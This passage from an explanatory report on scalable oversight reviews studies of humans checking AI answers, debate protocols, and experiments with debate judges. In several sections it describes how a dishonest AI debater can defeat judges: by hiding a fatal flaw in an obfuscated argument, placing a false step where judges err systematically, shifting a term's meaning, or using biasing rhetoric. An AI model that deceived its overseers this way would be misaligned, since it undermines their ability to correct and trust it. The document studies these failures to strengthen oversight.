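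Hiding the model's answer may not be enough to prevent this. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers who know a model is very capable may guess its answer and lean towards it.

### When a person can improve on the model

Suppose that a person gets 70 percent of doses right and a model gets 90 percent right. Suppose also that the person does equally well on the doses that the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The person sees each of the model's answers and either accepts it or, if it seems doubtful, replaces it with their own. If they doubt a share c of the model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, their joint accuracy is

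0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f × 0.7 + 0.1 × c × 0.7 = 0.9 − 0.27f + 0.07c

Replacing one of the model's wrong answers usually helps, and replacing a right one usually does no harm, but the model gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. The person therefore improves on the model only if c, the share of wrong answers they replace, is almost four times as large as f, the share of right answers they replace.

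| Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | Joint accuracy | Signal for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 88% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 93% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 97% | 1 |

The person's own accuracy and the model's are the same in every row. Only the person's ability to spot the model's errors changes, which moves the result from 70 to 97 percent.

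The last column shows the training signal that remains, here c − f, if the developer treats every doubted answer as rejected. An overseer who doubts half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones provides a usable signal, but has a lower joint accuracy than one who accepts everything and so provides no signal. A developer that judges assisted overseers by accuracy alone would therefore prefer the overseer who accepts everything.

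The same reasoning explains the result of Recchia and colleagues' first study. When there are two options and the model is right three times in four, people can beat it only by rejecting its wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject its right ones. The published figures imply that participants overturned about 38 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 18 percent of its right ones, only about twice the rate. Some of that 38 percent was luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation.

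### Combining human and AI judgments

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity. The calculation above generously assumed that the person does as well as usual on questions the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive AI answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority of three unaided raters was right on 62.5 percent of items overall, but on only 37 percent of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent.

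There was still a lot to gain from combining people's judgments with Sonnet's. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent. Pairing people with a model also had more potential than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, because the two models made more similar mistakes. In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people corrected the AI on only 8.9 percent of items, and combining the judgments improved on the AI alone by just 0.4 points.

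Help from an AI made the raters' mistakes more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. For other raters, Gemini split the task into parts and usually filled in most of them.

| | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

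With AI help, people did better on the items that the models got right but lost around 40 percent of their useful corrections, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People recognized 90 percent of detailed unsafe plans on their own, 81 percent with Sonnet's help, and 85 percent with Gemini's. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

Developers can also keep the AI's and the people's judgments separate and decide afterwards which to use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with 1,918 factual sentences from AI answers. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, and the majority vote of online raters was correct on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters 71.3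 percent. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent when the AI's verdict was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85 percent, but significantly worse when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, the combined system reached 91.3 percent.

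This is the best evidence that help can make up for a lack of skill, but the result depended on knowing when to ask people. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and even the best ones averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Their models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 percent of the time, and Gemini about 68 percent. Also, if only low-confidence answers go to people, nobody checks the wrong answers that the model is confident in.

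### What novices and skilled people gain

Help that is useful to beginners can harm the work of people with more practice. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with the same pool of raters, whose unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the low-confidence sentences. The full assistant, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help.

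This makes sense if people defer to the AI about as often after they improve as they did before. On sentences where the AI is right 60 percent of the time, copying it costs 2 points of accuracy for someone who would be right 62 percent of the time alone, and 20 points for someone who would be right 80 percent of the time. Long experience may protect people better than a few weeks of practice. In the small study of brain scans mentioned earlier, incorrect flags from software misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

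Few of these experiments compared non-experts with experts. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues found no sign that professional experience in medicine or law improved people's answers, but few participants had such experience, and it was relevant to at most half of the questions. In their first study, participants with stronger number skills did slightly better, and scores on a logical reasoning test mattered even less. A general aptitude test therefore seems a poor way to find people who can use AI help well.

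### What to measure before lowering the requirement

A developer that wants to replace specialists with assisted laypeople should have both groups judge the same items, with and without help. It should also score the AI's verdicts on those items. If assisted laypeople are no more accurate than the AI alone, their accuracy doesn't justify hiring them. Participants shouldn't learn the correct answers during the test, because they won't have them in the real work.

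The developer should then split the results by whether the AI was right. Overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, as happened with Gemini's help in Shi and colleagues' study. An ordinary sample contains too few mistakes to measure this well. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, 500 items include only about 50 mistakes, and if people catch 60 percent of those, the true rate could be from about 46 to 73 percent. The developer would do better to deliberately collect 200 of the AI's mistakes, which narrows the range to between 53 and 67 percent. These should be mixed with right answers in realistic proportions so that people don't learn to expect errors, and should include some mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

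The developer can reasonably lower the requirement if assisted laypeople catch at least as many of the AI's mistakes as the specialists do, raise no more false alarms, and catch the kinds of mistake that matter most. If they fall short, the developer can change the help before giving up on it. Showing evidence without a verdict is the best-supported option. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice, but they haven't tested this. The developer should record how long people take, because in that study working much longer didn't reliably lead to better answers.

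Like the test for error rates, the developer needs to repeat this one as the system under training changes. The developer also needs to repeat it after replacing the assistant and once the overseers have had some practice, since help that was useful in the first week may be harmful later.

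## What debate theory requires of a judge

An overseer with one AI assistant still has to notice when the assistant is wrong. In a debate, a second AI has a reason to point out the mistake, because it wins if the judge agrees. In theory, the judge can know far less than the debaters, because the judge settles only the last small point on which they disagree. But the judge has to decide that point correctly, and some dishonest arguments can win even when the judge makes no mistake.

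### Narrowing a dispute to one small point

Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are among the first million or so. A person can check whether one number is prime, but can't do this for a million. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, describe how two AI systems could settle the question. One, the proposer, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. The count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other AI, the challenger, says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The proposer can always win if it gives the true total, but loses with a false total if the challenger picks a half with a wrong count each time.

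*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. An AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function. The second disputes a single call to a software library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

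Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve, shows how much debate could help a judge in principle. A judge who answers questions alone can handle the class P, the problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps. ("Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) A judge who checks an AI's answers can handle NP, the problems whose answers can be checked in a reasonable number of steps. A judge of a debate can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real AI systems can't solve every problem in PSPACE.

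The judge may not even need to know what the technical terms mean. In another of their examples, the debaters agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. One of them then denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that this contradicts what the debaters agreed. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. A judge in this position needs less subject knowledge but more skill at following an argument.

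### Cross-examination

Cross-examination gets to the disputed point in one move:

1. Everyone agrees in advance on a computation that would answer the question, made up of simple steps that each combine two earlier values.
2. The proposer writes down the result of every step.
3. The challenger either accepts the whole computation or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
4. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, the challenger wins. If it is right, the proposer wins.

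If every step is right, the final answer is right too. So a proposer with a wrong answer must have written at least one wrong step or a last line that contradicts its answer, and the challenger can point to either.

For the 80-year-old woman with kidney disease, the agreed computation would be the formula on the drug label. A proposer that recommends 800 mg of gabapentin a day has to write a result for every step, including the multiplication by 0.85 for women. If it writes a clearance of 28.3, that result rules out the dose. If it leaves the clearance at 33.3, the challenger names that step. A layperson would probably have missed an omitted multiplication, but now the judge only has to see that 33.3 × 0.85 is not 33.3.

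This works only if the agreed computation is the right one. A proposer could carry out every step of the formula correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose for the 25-year-old whose kidneys had stopped working. The challenger would have to be allowed to dispute the formula itself, and the judge would have to decide whether the patient's kidney function was stable.

### How little the judge has to read

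Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by what they call Debate Query Complexity, or DQC. It is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays as well as possible. The length of the transcript doesn't count. Cross-examination gives an upper limit:

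DQC ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the step the challenger disputes, one gives that step's result, and two give its inputs. A computation of about a billion steps would take 33 bits. Most of the bits only identify the step, so the judge makes one small judgment in either case.

The paper's main theorem extends this to every problem that a debate of reasonable length can decide. If the question is n bits long, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, which grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, the proposer also writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and the challenger may name one wrong step in it. For a question of a million bits and a calculation of n³ steps, the judge reads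 at most about 63 bits instead of carrying out 10¹⁸ steps. That number can't go much lower, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 here, whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the wrong step if there is one. They also assume a judge who applies a fixed rule and never makes a mistake about the step in question. The paper does not settle what happens when the debaters have limited power or the final point is a matter of human judgment.

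More debates can make up for a judge's random mistakes, but not for systematic ones. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and the judge consistently misreads one unusual kind of step, which accounts for 10 of them. The judge would assess 99.999 percent of the steps correctly, but a dishonest proposer may need only one false step, and training would reward it for placing that step among those 10.

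### The threshold conjecture

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier that can make a judge's verdicts better or worse. Biased judges who change their minds when someone exposes the bias would reach better verdicts through debate than alone. But if judges gladly accept whatever supports their bias, debaters would learn to play to it, and the verdicts would be worse than without debate. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it.

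Training could produce a threshold in judge skill because debaters learn whatever wins. Training favours honesty if the best honest argument beats the best dishonest one 55 percent of the time, but deception if it wins only 45 percent of the time. A small difference in the judge's skill could therefore determine whether debaters learn to be honest or to deceive.

Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". There could be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges are below it on many of them. For example, a layperson might be above it when the dispute comes down to a line on a drug label, but below it when the dispute is about whether a patient's kidneys are stable. Irving and Askell don't know whether most people are above the threshold, and finding out will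 take experiments.

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. If the proposer opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the refutation may rest on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge doesn't. They suggest using majority votes, selecting or training judges better, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. A developer can also ask judges for their opinion after each statement. If a judge's opinion is still changing back and forth over the last statements, the debate hasn't settled the question.

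### Judges who are wrong on a small share of questions

Even good judges have blind spots. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving, then at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looks for a protocol that can tolerate some of them. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones.

Irving's protocol lets the challenger choose a rule that picks out certain questions, and answer those questions in place of the judge whenever the debate reaches them. The rule may cover no more than a fraction ε of all questions. With unlimited debaters, the proposer can win only with an argument that would hold up even if any such fraction of the judge's answers were wrong. The challenger can't write out a rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger and asking it afresh about each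 one. The developer would test the copy on sample questions to make sure it doesn't overrule the judge too often.

The challenger can overrule correct answers too, so a true claim needs several lines of support. A comment on the post uses an example from computer science to point out that this could be a problem for narrow subjects. Questions about gabapentin and kidney disease, for example, make up far less than 1 percent of all medical questions. With ε at 1 percent, the challenger could overrule the judge on every one of them, and so defeat any argument about the woman's dose.

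The condition also depends on which questions the developer counts. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the ones trained debaters end on, which could all be among the few that the judge gets wrong. The developer can observe these final questions by running debates, but still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones, so experience with human mistakes may not help judges much.

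The writer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε for questions without ground truth. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes spend more to get more accurate answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare the judges' answers with those. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". This option sets how much error the protocol will tolerate but doesn't measure how much error the judges make. The first option is sounder, but it requires experts who can judge the final questions, even if only for a test.

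Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate* to remove the need for a second debater. Debate requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, which they argue may be unrealistic. In their protocol, a single AI presents a conclusion that rests on many human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. If the conclusion would stand even with a fraction ε of those judgments wrong, a person needs to check only about 1/ε of them, while a mathematical protocol verifies the rest of the computation. This works because a false conclusion would require more than that fraction of the judgments to be false, and random checks would soon find one. If ε is 1 percent, 300 checks would miss every false judgment less than 5 percent of the time. The person's checks have to be right, and the method doesn't work for conclusions that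 depend on a single judgment.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination also requires the proposer to write out every step in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. In a more practical debate, the proposer would support its claim with a few subclaims, then break down only the one that the challenger disputes, and so on.

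In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when they tested debate with people as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates the problem with large numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and the question is whether x is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest proposer claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Both AI systems can work out that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which means factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers this large. The challenger has to guess in every round, and the debate almost certainly ends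 on a number that isn't a factor. The judge confirms this and the proposer wins. A more skilled judge would have made the same decision, because this judge answered the final question correctly.

### Prover-estimator debate

In that paper's protocol, the proposer, now called the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. The challenger, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was, and the prover loses points if it names the wrong direction.

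Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true but is still sure the overall claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding it. In the last round, a human judge decides whether one small claim is true, and the protocol compares the estimator's figure with that verdict.

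Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with the prover using not much more computing power than the prover has. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the scores can train a system to be right on most questions, but a single debate doesn't prove that its answer is correct.

An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the majority survives a few flawed studies, but if only 50 of 99 support it, one flawed study can overturn the majority. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, including most long mathematical proofs, where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the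 mathematics and using debate for less exact claims.

### Random checks and the cost of false alarms

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the challenger's job easier still. The challenger wins at once if it shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. Suppose the proposer claims that two thirds of studies support a drug, when fewer than half do. The proposer must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the studies. A sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so a random pick from the studies said to support the drug has at least a one in four chance of finding a misrepresented one.

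If the chance of following a false claim is one in four at each of an argument's three levels, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim. The judge makes only one judgment per debate, but the developer needs about 190 debates to have a 95 percent chance of exposing a false answer. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which AI systems can consult but not look inside. They count the challenger's checks as well as the judge's.

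The theory assumes that the judge is always right, but over so many debates even rare errors matter. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true claims, at random, an honest proposer would have an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates, so a single loss would be weak evidence of dishonesty. If the judge wrongly rejected only 0.1 percent, that chance would fall to 17 percent. The developer could instead compare how often proposers lose, since an honest one would lose 1 percent of its debates and a dishonest one about 2.5 percent. But telling these rates apart would take roughly 750 debates.

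Irving and colleagues propose having a reward model decide most debates in place of the human judge, though it would share the judge's systematic errors.

### Fewer judgments, with less room for error

In all these protocols, people make fewer and smaller judgments than they would by grading whole answers, but each judgment has to be more reliable. UK AISI (2025) sketches how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and good human input is one of the argument's main assumptions. The sketch assumes that training will average out random errors in that input, but it requires a limit on systematic ones. How low that limit must be is an open question, and the institute expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

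The sketch also describes how a debater might use the same term in different senses in different parts of the argument, an error that a judge who sees only the last claim can't catch. For example, "the normal dose" could mean the dose for healthy adults in one subclaim and the dose for patients with kidney disease in another. Each subclaim would be true by itself, but the conclusion wouldn't follow. Cross-examination penalizes this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

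A developer should therefore test judges on the questions that trained debates end on, using many more questions than the usual qualification test does. A judge who makes no mistakes on 300 such questions probably has an error rate below 1 percent, but showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

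## What experiments show about the skill of debate judges

Debate theory assumes that judges almost never get the last disputed point wrong. In experiments, people who read a debate and chose between two answers were right from about 50 to 88 percent of the time. The most accurate judges were trained or experienced and could also see verified quotations from the evidence, so the experiments don't show how much of their accuracy was due to skill.

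### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In the earliest tests with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers to hard questions about long texts in one or two turns. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but gave the debaters far more resources. The debaters had read a science fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, that the judges had not. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could comment after every round and decided when to end the debate. They were right 84 percent of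 the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy, where one person defended an answer that was wrong half the time.

These judges were far from typical. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Even so, in a third of the wrong verdicts the judge had ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

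Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judges again couldn't read the story. They were right 60 percent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 percent with consultancy and 88 percent with debate. If all their errors were random, a developer would need 25 times as many judgments from overseers with 60 percent accuracy as from perfect overseers, but only 1.7 times as many from overseers with 88 percent accuracy. People who could read the whole story scored 89 percent in earlier research, although Khan and colleagues expect such readers would do better on the questions in this experiment.

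Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21. They selected people based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often those verdicts agreed with other people's, deliberately ignoring whether the verdicts were correct. A developer could use the same method where nobody knows the correct answers, but it would also keep people who share a mistake. The 88 percent figure applies to this selected group, so ordinary recruits might have done worse.

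Judges' ability affected their accuracy. AI models judging this kind of debate, also without the story, reached 76 percent accuracy. When several AI models judged the same debates, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate every time.

It is less clear how much practice helps. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could adjust their approach, and Khan and colleagues trained their judges in advance. Both groups therefore had more practice than newcomers, but the overall accuracy figures don't separate the effect of practice from the judges' initial ability.

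### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an artificial advantage, since a judge who had time to read it wouldn't need their help. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested debates in which judges and debaters had the same information, on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. All their judges were AI models. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

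When the debaters could read a hidden text, debate made three of the four judges more accurate than they were without help. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better. When nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B was more accurate when it answered alone than when it judged a debate.
- GPT-3.5 improved with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant change.
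- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

This resembles the threshold of judge skill below which Irving and Askell conjectured that debate fails, but it also suggests an upper limit. A very weak judge may not be able to use the arguments, and a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues suspect another cause is that developers train models to answer questions rather than judge debates. Giving the judges up to six worked examples didn't significantly help, but more extensive training might.

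Debate did have a clear advantage over consultancy. In one comparison, the AI defended whichever answer it believed. Judges who heard a single consultant usually agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent could object, judges became much better at noticing a wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one. That trade is often worth making in training, because approving a wrong answer tends to do more damage than rejecting a right one.

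### Judges who start with a false belief

The largest recent test with human judges is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 507 judgments from people recruited through Prolific, none of them experts in the subjects. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three statements each, of up to 100 words per statement. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, and the judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

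Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft.
2. They chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it had only funded research and then lost interest.
3. They read a debate about the specific statements.
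4. They chose between the specific statements again.

The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the false general belief. This let them see whether debate corrected mistakes more often than it caused them.

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The consultant still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

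An accuracy of 57.6 percent is far too low for most uses. With 92 people, the true figure could be from about 47 to 67 percent, so the judges may have done no better than guessing after the debate. Even if their errors were entirely random, a developer would need about 43 times as many judgments as with perfect overseers. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group ended only 9 points ahead, which could be chance in groups this small, and it had started 10 points behind.

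Prior knowledge mattered more than the debate did:

| General belief at the start | Number of judges | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Debate helped the people with the false belief most, but more than half of them still chose the wrong answer afterwards. The gap between them and the people who knew the general fact was still 26 points after the debate, while the average gain from debate was 16. In the debate about flights, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976, and the other side said that nobody had built such aircraft successfully. A judge who doesn't remember Concorde has no way to check either statement. People who knew the general fact may also have differed in other ways, such as education, so that knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Still,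 the result suggests that a developer should test judges for basic knowledge of the field even when debaters supply the arguments.

Carro and colleagues built on Rahman and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which also divided judges by their prior beliefs. Its debates were about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to have firmer opinions. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges gained less from debate in that experiment than in theirs, though the earlier judges had started out more accurate. The smaller gain could be due to firmer opinions or to having less room to improve.

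Another 89 participants answered a final question, after the debate, about a different aspect of the same topic. For example, someone who had read the debate about flight bans might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. In this group, 58.4 percent chose correctly, nearly the same as in the group that answered the original question. This may mean that people updated their general belief and didn't just memorize one answer, but the result wasn't significantly better than guessing.

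AI judges in the same study did not consistently benefit from debate. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Three other leading models hardly changed. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The leading AI judges were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. People gained more from debate, but a developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these questions would have done better to ask the leading models.

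### Juries of judges

A developer can also have several people judge the same debate. After people had given their verdicts, Carro and colleagues grouped them into 72 juries of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When votes counted in proportion to each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

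The improvement over single judges is about what simple majority voting should produce. Across the three experiments that supplied the jurors, 58.6 percent of people were right after reading the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right about 63 percent of the time. But juries in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 44 percent of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes, compared with 86 percent for juries in which most had started with the true belief. A larger jury drawn from people with the false belief would therefore probably be wrong more often.

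In another experiment, discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate, then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading the debate and was 62.2 percent after talking. Voting separately takes less time and keeps people's errors independent.

Confident judges were right more often in this study. Of everyone who had judged a debate and answered the same question, including the participants in the group discussions, 61 percent were right. Of those who were at least 85 percent confident, 75 percent were right, but they made up only 28 percent of the judges. A developer could keep these judges' verdicts and send the remaining questions to someone with more knowledge.

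Discussion can make AI juries less accurate when the jurors resemble each other. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Making these panels agree on a verdict reduced their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and assigned different backgrounds. The number of jurors made no reliable difference, so a developer should vary the jurors before adding more.

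### Judges and biasing rhetoric

An honest debater can lose because the other side argues in a more appealing way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people, who each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The participants hadn't read the story and couldn't check what the debaters wrote about it.

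In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at one of four biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to early information), a preference for longer arguments, a tendency to overlook fallacies, and a tendency to trust jargon. The honest side used this rhetoric in half of these debates and the dishonest side in the other half. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people saw each kind of rhetoric.

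The researchers also kept a biased version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the biased side and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of unselected rhetoric. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the figure could still be realistic for a trained debater.

A shift of this size matters most when judges are only slightly better than chance. Suppose honest debaters win 55 percent of the time. If dishonest debaters then learn to gain 8.6 points through rhetoric, honest ones win only about 46 percent of the time, and training starts to reward dishonesty. With judges who are right 88 percent of the time, the same shift would leave honest debaters winning about 79 percent. More skilled judges can therefore provide a safety margin even if they are no better at resisting rhetoric.

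The judges in this study identified the culprit about 52 percent of the time overall, and 51 percent when neither side used biased rhetoric. The stories were designed to be hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original mystery had most often suspected.

Participants reported how much experience they had of judging debates and taking part in them, how familiar they were with detective puzzles, and how well they knew the bias in question. None of these predicted better accuracy or consistently protected them against the rhetoric. People who knew detective puzzles well were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who didn't, though with so many comparisons this difference may be chance. Participants also reported their education, but the analysis of expertise doesn't include it. Self-reports are a poor measure of skill, so a proper test could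 still identify better judges. The results do suggest that a developer shouldn't hire people just because they have debated before.

Noticing the rhetoric offered limited protection. The 88 people who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others who saw a biased debate. But they were no better at finding the culprit, because the biased side was honest about half the time. An overseer who learns to distrust a style of argument may simply reject more true answers.

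Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Much of this gap came from one story, in which 85 percent of the people who used physical evidence found the culprit and only 25 percent of the others did. In the easiest story, relying on physical evidence gave no advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and responses to counterarguments, but they haven't tested one.

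They also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. That would be a much larger effect than that of rhetoric. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so the honest side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the difference could just as well mean that the two in which the honest side spoke first were easier. A developer should still vary the order, since doing so takes no extra work.

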